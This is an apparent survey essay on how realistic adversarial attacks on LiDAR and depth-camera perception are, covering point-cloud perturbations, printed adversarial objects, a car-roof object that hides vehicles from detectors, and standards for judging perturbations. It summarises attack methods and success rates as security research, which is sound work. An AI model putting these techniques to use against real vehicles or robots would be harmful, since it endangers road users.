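# The realism of adversarial threat models for LiDAR and depth-sensor perception

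## How depth sensors produce their data and what a threat model states

Many self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones use depth sensors to measure the shape of the space around them. The usual sensor on the road is LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost all recent robotaxi services use it. Indoor robots and phones more often carry a depth camera. Both kinds of sensor produce a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions, and a neural network then detects cars, people and obstacles in it.

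Small, deliberate changes to a neural network's input can produce badly wrong outputs. Researchers have shown this many times for point clouds, often by moving some of the points in a data file and running the network again. An attacker at the roadside cannot edit that file, so how much of this work applies to a working sensor depends on how the sensor produces each point.

### From laser pulse to point

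A LiDAR has two halves, which *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) calls the rangefinder and the scanning system. The rangefinder emits light and times its return; the scanning system steers the beam. For a single measurement, the sensor fires a short pulse of near-infrared light and its electronics register the direction and the firing time. The pulse hits a surface and scatters, and a little of the light comes back to a photodetector. A processor then picks the echo out of the detector's signal and determines when it arrived and how strong it was, a sequence that *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) sets out in detail. The distance follows from the delay Δt and the speed of light c:

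d = c·Δt / 2

The distance formula divides by two because the light travels to the object and back. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance. An echo from a car 30 m away arrives after 200 nanoseconds, and one from a wall 200 m away arrives after about 1.3 microseconds. To shift a point by 15 cm, an attacker must therefore shift the apparent arrival time of its echo by one nanosecond.

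A distance alone does not locate anything. To get a point, the sensor lays the distance off along the beam. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives an equation for this step which, in different letters, amounts to

p = o + d·u

Here o is the sensor's origin and u is a unit vector along the beam. The echo's timing affects only d, while u comes from the sensor's own record of where it was pointing. A false echo can therefore move a point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways. Sideways movement requires an error in the sensor's record of u or o.

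The sensor repeats this over a grid of directions. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) uses data from two rotating models. The Velodyne VLP-16 has 16 vertical channels and takes 1,800 horizontal samples per turn, or 28,800 rays, at ten turns a second. The Ouster OS1 has 64 channels and takes 1,024 samples per turn, or 65,536 rays. Some newer sensors scan with a moving micro-mirror instead of rotating, and "flash" models light the whole field of view at once. When a sensor sweeps its beam, movement during the sweep distorts the data. A car at motorway speed moves about 3 m in a tenth of a second. Each return can carry its own timestamp so that software can correct the distortion.

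Along with position, the sensor reports intensity, the strength of the echo. According to *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022), intensity depends on the emitter, the receiving optics, the distance, how well the surface reflects and how much light is lost in the air. On Velodyne's scale, a perfect matte reflector that is seen head-on and fills the beam scores 100. In Rife and Li's data, a retroreflective sign scored about 180 and the outer twigs of a tree scored under 10.

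A laser beam is a narrow cone, so it can strike two things at once, such as a leaf and the wall behind it, and produce an echo from each. Some sensors let the user choose whether to keep the strongest echo or the last one, and newer models can record several. Aerial surveyors prefer the last echo because it comes from the ground beneath thin tree cover. Driving systems generally keep the strongest, so an attacker can replace the true echo with a brighter false pulse.

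A sensor's readings can jump even when nobody is interfering with it. Rife and Li took 30 successive frames from a nearly motionless sensor and followed one ray that hit a window. Three readings came from the glass, about 11.2 m away, and the rest apparently came from the room behind it. Readings from rays through trees jumped by as much as 2 m. Readings from solid surfaces were far steadier, with a standard deviation between 0.8 and 2 cm, so a displacement of a few millimetres is within the sensor's ordinary noise. Some pulses produce no detectable echo, and those rays yield no point.

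### Three kinds of depth camera

A depth camera gives a distance for every pixel of an image. Zollhöfer (2019), in *Commodity RGB-D Sensors*, sorts these devices by physical principle.

*Stereo* cameras work roughly as a pair of eyes does. Two cameras sit side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between their two images than a distant one. The shift, in pixels, is the disparity. With f for the focal length in pixels and B for the baseline, the distance between the cameras, depth is

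Z = f·B / disparity

Because depth varies inversely with disparity, depth error grows with the square of distance. Differentiating the formula gives an error in Z of Z²/(f·B) times the error in disparity, which *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) puts at about a tenth of a pixel. For a camera with f = 600 pixels and B = 7 cm, the depth error is about 1 cm at 2 m and about 15 cm at 8 m. Matching is the fragile step because software has to find the same physical spot in both images. A blank wall has no distinct features to match, and a repeating pattern has several equally good candidates.

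*Structured light* solves stereo's problem with blank walls by replacing one of the cameras with a projector that casts a known infrared pattern. Zollhöfer describes the projector as an inverse camera, and the geometry is the same as in stereo. *Kinect Range Sensing* (2015) gives the same formula with B as the distance between projector and camera, which is 7.5 cm in the first Microsoft Kinect. Strong sunlight washes out the pattern, and a second device projecting its own pattern into the scene can interfere with the matching. Some of Intel's RealSense cameras combine two infrared cameras with a projector and fall back on ordinary stereo when sunlight washes out the pattern.

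*Time-of-flight* cameras apply the LiDAR principle to a whole array of pixels at once. Horaud, Hansard and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies*, separate two versions. Pulsed cameras time a flash of light directly. Continuous-wave cameras emit light whose brightness rises and falls at a fixed modulation frequency f_m, and they measure how far the returning wave lags behind the outgoing one. For a phase lag φ in radians,

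d = c·φ / (4π·f_m)

Phase repeats after a full cycle, so two surfaces whose distances differ by c/(2·f_m) give the same reading. At 20 MHz that difference is 7.5 m, and cameras combine several frequencies to tell the possible distances apart. At the edge of an object, light from the foreground and the background lands on the same pixel, and the camera reports a surface between them. Zollhöfer calls this natural fault flying pixels. Light that reaches the pixel after bouncing off a mirror or a second wall causes related errors.

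### Calibration

Turning distances into points takes stored numbers as well as measurements. Intrinsic calibration describes the inside of one sensor: a camera's focal length and image centre, or the exact angle of each beam in a LiDAR. Extrinsic calibration is the stored position and orientation of a sensor relative to the vehicle or to another sensor. Software uses it to move every point into a common frame, by a rotation R and a shift t:

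p_vehicle = R·p_sensor + t

An error in R or t moves the whole cloud as one rigid body. A one-degree rotation error shifts points at a range of 50 m by nearly 90 cm.

Engineers often judge extrinsic calibration by whether LiDAR points line up with the camera image, but *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can line up well while the LiDAR's own geometry is wrong. The team built six aluminium rigs to one design, machined to about 0.1 mm, each with the same models of camera and LiDAR, and estimated each LiDAR's position by filming and scanning a moving checkerboard. The estimates missed the design position by 7.57 mm on average, and each unit had its own repeatable error. The estimated extrinsics had compensated for small errors in the LiDARs' vertical beam angles. Correcting the angles cut the average miss to 3.04 mm, and when the team swapped two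 LiDARs between rigs, the corrections stayed with the sensors. These are ordinary manufacturing errors of a few millimetres, with no attacker involved, but they weaken the argument that two sensors must both be right if they agree.

### From points to a driving decision

*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR perception, divides a self-driving system into perception, localisation, planning and control. A LiDAR can deliver millions of points a second, so perception software often first groups the points into cells and keeps a summary of each, such as average height, intensity and point density. The detector, a neural network, takes these summaries or the raw points and outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

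Most advanced systems add sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. *Physical AI* distinguishes between fusing raw measurements, intermediate features inside a network, and finished estimates. A single system may use more than one type of fusion. A tracker then links detections from frame to frame and estimates each object's motion, while localisation places the vehicle on a map. The planner chooses a path, and the controller turns it into steering and braking.

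These parts run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that detects objects about 30 times a second, plans 10 times a second, updates its 3D map twice a second and adjusts its flight 200 times a second. In some newer systems, one learned model does much of this work, and the parts are less distinct.

A perception error such as a missed obstacle can cause a collision, but a later frame or another sensor can also override the error first. A detector failure is therefore weaker evidence than the result of an end-to-end test, which measures what the whole vehicle does.

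### Evasion, poisoning and the four parts of a threat model

The terms for attacks on such systems come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard terms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An adversarial example is an input that stays close to an original, by some measure of distance, but makes the model give an output the attacker wants. The perturbation is the change the attacker makes to the original.

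In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters what a finished model receives during use, for example by aiming a laser at a passing car. *Poisoning* happens earlier, during training. The attacker alters the data or the model so that the trained model misbehaves later, for example by filling an online shop with invented customers and ratings that its recommender system learns from. A backdoor attack does both, since the attacker plants a pattern during training and presents the same pattern to the model in use.

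A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can reach. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which concerns a laser attack on a vehicle's sense of its own position, has a compact one:

| Part | What *D-SLAMSpoof* assumes |
|---|---|
| Wants | To make the vehicle misjudge its position and leave its intended path |
| Knows | The vehicle's route and the specifications of its LiDAR |
| Can change | The points that one laser device can inject from outside |
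| Can reach | A spot beside the route, with no access to onboard software or sensor data |

Readers can check each row, for example by asking whether a single device can inject that many points or how an attacker would learn the route. They can check the goal against an estimate cited in the paper that a position error of 0.29 m on general roads, or 0.74 m on highways, may be enough for a vehicle to leave its lane.

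Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of sensor vulnerabilities, report that most studies assume an attacker who never touches the victim's sensor but has examined an identical unit or read its documentation. They sort the attacker's aims into making measurements unavailable, making them false and stealing private information. Spoofing makes measurements false by feeding the sensor a false signal that it processes as genuine.

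The two vocabularies do not match well in the third row of the table. Vassilev and colleagues list "testing data control" among the attacker's capabilities, meaning the power to add perturbations to what a deployed model receives. An attacker has this control over a website that classifies uploaded pictures, because the attacker supplies the file. For a LiDAR on a moving car, the term omits the hard part, which is how the attacker changes the sensor's data. A roadside laser and a compromised data cable would both count as control of the test data, but they give the attacker very different power over the points.

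### Two meanings of "white-box"

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the machine-learning system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues accept that white-box assumptions are very strong, but defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case.

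Sato and colleagues apply the terms white-box and black-box to the *sensor*. They call a laser attack white-box if it is synchronised, meaning timed to the victim sensor's pulses, because the attacker has to know the scanning pattern in advance. They call an asynchronised attack, which needs no such timing, black-box. An attack's label for the sensor can differ from its label for the neural network that processes the data. Adv-LiDAR, an early attempt to inject a false object, is white-box in both senses because it exploits the internals of a particular network and depends on precise timing. Two later injection attacks in the same survey of the field need only a pattern shaped like the surface of a vehicle, so they are black-box towards the network, though still white-box towards the LiDAR.

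More recent papers vary in how carefully they separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the sensor, so the term "black-box" alone is a poor guide to how hard an attack is. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), which proposes fooling a camera and a LiDAR together, describes its attacker as black-box with respect to the perception and fusion models, but assumes the attacker has general knowledge of the sensing hardware and can synchronise the false signals. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks, calls its roadside attacker practical because the attack needs only publicly available scan patterns and no model parameters. This is a fair point about secrecy, since a company can hide its network's weights more easily than the behaviour of a sensor anyone can buy. But a published pattern helps the attacker only while the sensor follows it predictably, and some newer LiDARs fire at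 irregular times or mark their pulses.

### Routes into the data

What an attacker can change depends on where the attack enters the system. Xiao and colleagues divide a typical sensor into the part that responds to the physical world, the circuits that amplify and digitise its signal, the interface that passes the data on and the power supply, and treat each as a possible source of vulnerability. They exclude objects designed to fool a neural network because such objects exploit no flaw in the sensor. The sensor measures the object's shape correctly, and the network misinterprets it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious software hidden inside a LiDAR, observes that the earlier attacks it reviews, which use jamming, spoofing or placed objects, all assume an adversary outside the sensor.

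The equation p = o + d·u suggests what an attacker can change by each route. An object in the scene or a well-timed flash of light changes the distance d, one ray at a time. Altered calibration changes the directions or the coordinate frame shared by all the points, and so moves many points together. Setting all three coordinates of every point freely, as one can when editing a file, seems to require control of the sensor's software or write access, the ability to change sensor data after it has been measured. Radio interference is harder to classify because it disturbs the electronics that turn the received light into a measurement. These are inferences from the geometry, and experiments are needed to establish which changes an attacker can actually make by each route.

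## Moving individual points, and attempts to build the result

Research on attacking point clouds began with the generous assumption that the attacker can move every point anywhere. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) used a method that already fooled image classifiers to attack PointNet, a neural network whose input is a plain list of points. PointNet computes features for each point separately, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. The points that supply these values, known as critical points, largely determine the output.

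### The optimisation and its distances

Let X be a clean cloud of n points x_1, …, x_n. The attacker adds a displacement δ_i to each point, which gives an altered cloud X′, and wants the network to assign X′ to a chosen wrong class t. Xiang and colleagues look for the displacements that minimise

f(X′) + λ·D(X, X′)

The first term is the misclassification loss,

f(X′) = max( max_{k≠t} Z_k(X′) − Z_t(X′), 0 )

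where Z_k is the network's raw score for class k. The loss is positive while some other class outscores t, and it reaches zero once t has caught up with the leader. The second term is the distance between the clean and the altered cloud, multiplied by a weight λ. If λ is too small, the damage becomes obvious; if it is too large, the label never changes. Xiang and colleagues therefore try ten values of λ by binary search and keep the smallest perturbation that works.

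Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, use a fixed budget instead. They minimise the misclassification loss subject to D(X, X′) ≤ ε, and pull the perturbation back within this budget after every step. This makes comparisons fairer because every attack has the same limit on movement.

Three distances are common:

- L2: D = √( Σ_i ‖x_i′ − x_i‖² )
- Chamfer: D = (1/|X′|) · Σ_{y∈X′} min_{x∈X} ‖y − x‖²
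- Hausdorff: D = max_{y∈X′} min_{x∈X} ‖y − x‖²

The L2 distance compares each point with its own earlier position, so it needs a one-to-one match between the points in the two clouds. Chamfer and Hausdorff compare each altered point with the nearest clean point, so they still work when the attacker adds points. Chamfer averages these distances, and Hausdorff takes the largest. The formulas above are Xiang and colleagues' one-way versions. Other papers measure in both directions or leave out the square, so distances from different papers are often not comparable.

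### Shifting, adding and deleting points

The test objects came from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn shapes in 40 categories. Xiang and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each object and scaled the result to fit a ball of radius 1. They took 25 objects from each of ten classes and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 attempts. Shifting points succeeded every time, with an average L2 distance of 0.30. If every point moved equally, each would move a little under 1% of the ball's radius, or about 2 cm on a car 4.5 m long.

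Adding points also succeeded every time, with about 50 to 90 extra points on average. Adding them in compact clusters succeeded less often. One ball-shaped cluster near the object worked in 78.8% of attempts, and three worked in 99.3%. With miniature aeroplanes instead of balls, the figures were 54.6% and 97.3%. Xiang and colleagues did not allow deletion, because they wanted the points to keep covering the surface, but other researchers soon tried it. In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) argue that deletion is the weakest of the three variants and shifting the strongest, because an attack is stronger when it can adjust more points.

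Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, shifted only one point. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of objects against PointNet, 99.1% against its successor PointNet++ and 90.9% against DGCNN, a network that links neighbouring points in a graph. But the point has to move far. Against PointNet it moved about 0.85 on average, on a scale where the object spans −1 to 1, and against PointNet++ it moved about 16, several times the size of the whole object. The Chamfer distance for PointNet is still below 0.001 because it averages that point's movement over 1,024 points.

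In *Hide in Thicket* (2024), Lou, Jia and colleagues ran ten attacks on ModelNet40 objects, and every one fooled the undefended networks at least 96% of the time. Success rates this high no longer separate good attacks from poor ones, and researchers have turned to harder tests. One is transfer to a network that the attacker did not use. Xiang and colleagues' shifted points fooled other networks in only 1.9% to 5.5% of cases, and the 5.5% was for another PointNet that differed only in its random starting weights. Hamdi and colleagues raised success on unseen networks by up to 40% by requiring the altered cloud to fool the classifier twice, once directly and once after a second network had compressed and rebuilt the cloud. Other tests check whether an attack still works after stray points are removed, or after the altered shape is made into a real object.

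### What the digital attack assumes

These attacks are all digital and rely on three assumptions, the first of which is write access. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) explicitly assumes that the attacker knows the network completely and can change the points before the network receives them.

The second is independent control of all three coordinates of every point. For 1,024 points, the attacker can set 3,072 values.

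The third is that ModelNet40 clouds lack scan geometry. They cover the whole object evenly, including the back and the underside, and have no sensor position. A LiDAR measures in a fixed set of directions and receives echoes only from surfaces that face it, and its points become sparser with distance. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, point out that a LiDAR may be unable to produce an arbitrarily edited cloud, because its lasers fire at fixed angular steps and light travels in straight lines. Xiang and colleagues concede in a footnote that how to add their points in the real world "is still a question".

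Starting from real scans does not remove these assumptions. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) includes a test on ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,902 objects scanned in real scenes. The attack reduced the accuracy of a PointNet trained on attacked examples from 75.2% to 16.8%. The point clouds came from a sensor, but the attack still edited individual points in the data. The paper gives this test less weight than those on ModelNet40 because even people cannot recognise some of the clean scans. Researchers disagree about whether such edits are a fair test of a network, but a high success rate under these assumptions does not show what someone with a laser or a 3D printer could do.

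### What a change in timing can reach

False light comes closest to point-by-point control, since a laser could in principle give each ray its own delay. In the equation p = o + d·u, such a delay changes only the distance d along the beam direction u. If the attacker makes the echo on ray i appear later by a time τ_i, the point moves by

δ_i = (c·τ_i / 2)·u_i

A negative τ_i means an earlier echo, which brings the point closer. The attacker therefore sets one number per ray instead of three. Any displacement δ produced by the optimisation has a component along the ray, (δ·u)u, and a component perpendicular to it, and changing the echo's timing can achieve only the first.

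If a displacement δ is equally likely to point in any direction, each of three perpendicular axes accounts for |δ|²/3 of its squared length on average. With one axis along the ray, a third of the squared length is in the reachable direction and two thirds are across it. The reachable part is therefore typically 1/√3 of the full length, or 58%.

Moving a point 2 cm straight along the beam, as in the car example, requires a timing change of 2 × 0.02 / (3 × 10⁸) seconds, or 0.13 nanoseconds. The attacker would have to produce a different timing change for each point on the car, all with that precision. The changes would also be hard to distinguish from the sensor's ordinary noise.

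A sensor that takes 1,800 samples per turn has rays 0.2° apart, so neighbouring rays are 7 cm apart at a range of 20 m. A point moved 2 cm sideways would lie between two rays, in a direction where the sensor takes no measurement.

The one-third figure is an average over random directions and does not measure how often an attack would succeed. The displacements that an optimiser finds are not random, and an attacker who knows the rays could optimise the delays from the start, instead of computing free displacements and discarding two thirds of them. Some set of delays might still fool the network. The attacker might also suppress a point on one ray and create one on the next, which would amount to a sideways move in steps of 7 cm. However, the 100% success rate cannot be assumed to hold under the ray constraint, because that result came from a much larger space of possible changes.

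It also qualifies a suggestion by Wen and colleagues that an adversarial cloud could guide a LiDAR spoofer. The spoofer could not reproduce the cloud as computed. It would need a new cloud computed along the victim's rays, and experiments would have to show how accurately a laser can place even those points.

### From smooth clouds to deformed shapes

An object in the scene also changes the distance on each ray, but its surface makes the distances on neighbouring rays depend on each other. An adversarial cloud that is to be built as a physical object must therefore describe a plausible surface, which unconstrained optimisation tends not to produce. Wen and colleagues found that it usually moves a few points a long way and barely moves the rest, which leaves spikes on the surface.

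Spikes are also easy to filter out. Statistical outlier removal computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and discards points whose average is unusually large. When Wen and colleagues discarded 1% of the points, about ten out of 1,024, the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' attack fell from 100% to 1.42%.

Their own method adds a smoothness term to the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. The term penalises any difference between the clean and altered clouds in how sharply the surface bends around each point. With the same 1% removed, 83.47% of the attacks still worked, but this dropped to 31.58% with 10% removed and 11.71% with 20%. In 1,500 comparisons, online participants chose the new method's clouds over Xiang and colleagues' as closer to the original 82% of the time.

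A smoothness term only makes spikes expensive. Each point still has its own three coordinates, and Lou and colleagues observe that a few points always escape the penalty when the misclassification is hard to achieve. Shape attacks build the connection between points into the attack itself. Liu and colleagues tried three:

- *Resampling* estimates the surface after every step and spreads about half of the points evenly over it again.
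- *Sticks* attaches up to 100 thin rods to the surface.
- *Sinks* places 30 control points, each of which drags the nearby part of the cloud with it, with an influence that fades with distance. The attacker sets 90 numbers, and all 1,024 points follow.

They compared these with per-point attacks on PointNet, with and without outlier removal:

| Attack | Success, no filter | Success, outliers removed |
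|---|---|---|
| Per-point, L2 limit | 99.1% | 56.9% |
| Per-point, Chamfer penalty | 100.0% | 49.3% |
| Resampling | 97.5% | 81.6% |
| Sticks | 93.8% | 86.8% |
| Sinks | 99.9% | 84.7% |

The shape attacks are slightly weaker than the per-point attacks without a filter, but they keep far more of their strength with one. The filter itself causes some errors, since PointNet misclassified 5.6% of the clean objects after filtering. The per-point attacks succeed much more often here than in Wen and colleagues' test, probably in part because Liu and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, while Wen and colleagues require a particular one. The shape attacks are much easier to see. Liu and colleagues suggest using them on real objects before a scan and using the subtle per-point changes on data files, but they tested both only on files.

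Lou and colleagues tried to make deformation less visible. People readily notice a dent in a smooth surface but not a small change to a complicated one, so their attack bends the surface where the curvature already varies a great deal, using the same kind of fading influence as the sinks. It fooled PointNet on 87.86% of objects after outlier removal. It also fooled a PointNet trained to resist per-point attacks 99.76% of the time, so robustness to moved points did not carry over to bent surfaces.

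### Printing and rescanning

To turn an adversarial cloud into an object, an attacker has to fit a surface to the points and print it. When the print is scanned, the scanner samples new points on that surface, which causes much of the attack's loss of effectiveness. Wen and colleagues note that a per-point attack can work either by deforming the surface or by sliding points along the unchanged surface into an unusual arrangement. A new scan completely undoes the second kind.

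They therefore changed their method to favour deformation. After each step, the algorithm keeps only the part of each displacement perpendicular to the original surface, which again leaves one free number per point, and a further term keeps the points evenly spread. Success still fell sharply when Wen and colleagues fitted a surface to each altered cloud and drew new points from it. After this resampling, 19.65% of the attacks still fooled PointNet, 11.20% fooled PointNet++ and 8.24% fooled DGCNN. The corresponding rates for an earlier method by Tsai and colleagues, also meant for real objects, were 14.78%, 6.24% and 4.17%.

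All of that loss happened in software, before the team printed anything. They then printed and scanned 15 of the successful cases, and 11 still fooled PointNet. If those 15 were typical, about 14% of the original attacks would survive the whole process (0.1965 × 11/15), but 15 objects are too few for more than a rough estimate.

Lou and colleagues identify three sources of an attack's strength that are lost when the object is built and rescanned. Stray points either disappear or become visible lumps. Points that slide along the surface lose their arrangement in the new scan. Some attacks also gain strength by rotating, scaling or shifting the whole cloud, which a printed object cannot preserve because someone may put it down differently. To remove these advantages, they resample the surface and choose a pose unfavourable to the attack before every optimisation step, so that only deforming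 the shape can help. They printed and rescanned objects that still fooled the classifier, but report no success rate for them.

The best printing results come from a team that never used a free cloud of points. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, start from a mesh, a surface made of triangles, and move its corners. Since the surface exists throughout, they do not have to reconstruct it. To keep it natural, they require that any short curve drawn on the surface keeps nearly the same length, and they enforce this through the curvature at each corner:

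K = (2π − Σθ) / A

Here Σθ is the sum of the triangle angles meeting at the corner, and A is the area around it. On a flat surface the angles add up to a full circle and K is zero. At the tip of a spike they add up to much less and K is large, so a penalty on changes in K discourages spikes. Other terms keep the surface from passing through itself, which can make a mesh impossible to print and also causes scanning errors.

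This attack fooled PointNet on 98.45% of objects in software. When it also had to work under rotation, success fell to 82.50% if the method optimised against the most harmful rotations it could find, and to 76.20% if it optimised against random ones. The team then printed and rescanned 50 objects from each version, and the success rates were 80.12% and 72.36%. (Neither figure is a whole number of objects out of 50, so the team presumably tested each object more than once.) Printing and scanning therefore lowered success by only two to four percentage points, while rotation lowered it by about sixteen even in the better version. Together with Wen and colleagues' results, this suggests that most of the earlier loss came from turning points into a surface and not from the printer.

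Success rates for the same attack can differ widely between papers. Miao and colleagues report that their attack still fools PointNet 85.42% of the time after outlier removal, while Lou and colleagues report 19.79% for the same attack. They had adjusted the settings of every attack to compare visibility, and a weaker deformation may explain the gap. The printing experiments used scanners made for digitising objects. A LiDAR on a moving car would measure one side of the object from many metres away, with far fewer points.

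### An object on a car roof

Tu and colleagues asked what shape, placed on the roof of a car, would stop a LiDAR detector from finding the car. A roof is a convenient place because gravity holds the object there, other traffic seldom blocks the view of it, and drivers already carry furniture and canoes on their roofs.

The object begins as a sphere-like mesh with 162 vertices and 320 triangles. The optimisation can move each vertex within a box that limits the finished object to about 1.4 m across and 1 m high. It can also shift the whole object by up to 10 cm horizontally, but not vertically, so the object doesn't sink into the roof or float above it. A smoothness term keeps each vertex close to the centre of its neighbours. The attacker therefore controls fewer than 500 numbers, which set the object's shape and position rather than the positions of individual LiDAR points.

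The points come from a simulated sensor. For each car, the software estimates where the roof is, puts the mesh on it and traces rays at the angular spacing of the LiDAR that recorded the scene. It adds a point to the scan wherever a ray hits the mesh. The detector then processes the scan, and the optimisation changes the mesh to lower the detector's confidence in every candidate box that overlaps the car. With rays 0.2° apart, about 20 rays in each row hit an object 1.4 m wide at 20 m, and about 10 hit it at 40 m, so the attacker gains little from finer detail. To make the same object work on every car, Tu and colleagues optimised it over the 6,864 cars in the training part of KITTI, a public set of driving scans, and tested it on 6,544 others.

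The attack counts as a success when the detector finds a car without the object and misses it with the object. The object hid 77.3% of cars from PIXOR, a detector that divides the scene into cells and records which ones contain points. It hid 80.9% from a version of PIXOR that records how densely the points fill each cell. The success rate was 57.5% against PointPillar, which groups points into vertical columns, and 32.3% against PointRCNN, which works on the raw points. Against PointRCNN, the attack almost never worked close to the sensor, where a car returns many points and the detector can propose a box from each one. The unaltered sphere, at the same size, had little effect on the one PIXOR version tested.

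Knowing the detector also mattered. An object made for PIXOR hid only 8.2% of cars from PointPillar, although one made for PointPillar hid 54.9% from PIXOR.

Even without optimisation, an ordinary couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from PIXOR, and a canoe hid 26.9%. When Tu and colleagues optimised the shapes by moving each corner of the mesh up to 3 cm, the figures rose to 68.6% and 59.5%, and a separate classifier still recognised both objects correctly.

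The title calls these objects physically realisable, and their shapes are, but Tu and colleagues neither printed one nor put one on a car. The driving scans are real, but the object exists only in software. *Adaptive Local Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds for Augmented Reality* (Liu, Zheng and Wang, 2023) nevertheless lists the work under physical attacks, alongside printed objects and reflective objects such as drones placed in the scene. The simulated rays meet the object's surface exactly, whereas a real sensor would add a centimetre or two of scatter, not much less than the 3 cm adjustments to the couch. The simulation also adds the object's points to the recorded scan but, as described, does not remove the points behind it that a solid object would block. Later teams have printed objects intended to fool a camera and a LiDAR together.

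The weakness arises partly because cars with cargo on the roof are rare in the training data. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random shapes on the roofs of some cars, then optimised a new object against the retrained detector. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary scenes. Training with shapes optimised during the process lowered it to 10.8%.

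## How the legitimacy of a perturbation is judged

Moving each point of a car by about 2 cm can fool a classifier, and a couch on the roof can hide the car from a detector. The first change is possible only in a data file, while the second is easy to make physically but large and obvious. Researchers use at least five rules to judge whether a perturbation is legitimate, often without saying which, and the choice of rule determines whether either change counts as a fair test of a network.

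### Five standards

The most common rule sets a small limit ε on the distance between the original and the altered input, like the one Hamdi and colleagues used. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) states that the rule assumes such a small change leaves the correct answer the same, so a different answer from the network must be an error. Anyone can compute the distance, which makes attacks easy to score. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) reports that the researchers who introduced the rule for images meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

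A second standard is how a person perceives the altered input. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish two versions. An *indistinguishable* perturbation is one that a person cannot detect by comparison with the original. A *content-preserving* perturbation may be obvious, as long as the picture still shows the same thing. *Hi-ALPS* (2025), a robustness test of six LiDAR detectors, treats imperceptibility as a basic requirement for an adversarial example, but its visual check is that a human observer can still recognise the objects, which shows only that the perturbation is content-preserving.

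Physical realisability comes from work on printed patches, patterned clothing and similar objects. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 100 studies, describe two steps that a digital attack skips. The attacker has to manufacture the pattern (M), and a sensor then has to sample it again (R) under some set of conditions c, such as light, distance and weather:

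x′ = x + R(M(δ), c)

Both steps destroy fine detail, so they usually erase a tiny perturbation δ. Wang and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that the perturbation's norm be tiny and ask for changes that are "perceptible but not conspicuous".

Software can also reject an input before it reaches a person or model. Many kinds of data obey fixed relationships. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) accept an altered input as feasible only if it satisfies all the relationships for its kind of data. For a LiDAR scan, the software could check that every point lies on one of the sensor's rays and that no point appears behind an opaque surface on the same ray.

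The last standard is economic. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that threat models should include costs, because attackers choose the cheapest method that achieves their aim. On this view, a perturbation can be small, printable and plausible but still be a poor test if attackers have a cheaper option. Most of the digital attacks described so far follow the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input alters the network's output fastest.

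### Changing features and changing objects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) combines several of these standards in one formal scheme, developed for malware. A malware detector converts each program into a vector of features, such as the permissions it requests. Changing a number in that vector is easy, but the attacker then needs a working program that matches the changed vector.

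Let Z be the *problem space*, the set of real objects, and X the *feature space*, the set of vectors that the model receives. A function φ converts an object z into its features x = φ(z). For a target class t, let f_t(x) be the best score of any other class minus the score of t, much like Xiang and colleagues' misclassification loss. The model chooses t when f_t is negative. A feature-space attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes f_t(x + δ) negative, within a set of rules Ω on how features may change. A problem-space attack looks for a sequence T of changes to the object itself:

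minimise f_t(φ(T(z))), subject to Γ

Γ contains four constraints:

- *Available transformations* are the changes that the attacker is able to make.
- *Preserved semantics* means that the object still does what the attacker needs. Altered malware must still do its damage, and automated tests can check this.
- *Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the object takes it for a normal one.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attack survives steps outside the model, such as compression or noise filters.

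Meeting these constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. For example, an attacker who adds one function call to a program may also have to add valid parameters and import other code. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features, η. The model receives x + δ + η instead of the intended x + δ. The side effects can help or hurt the attack, and with software the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance.

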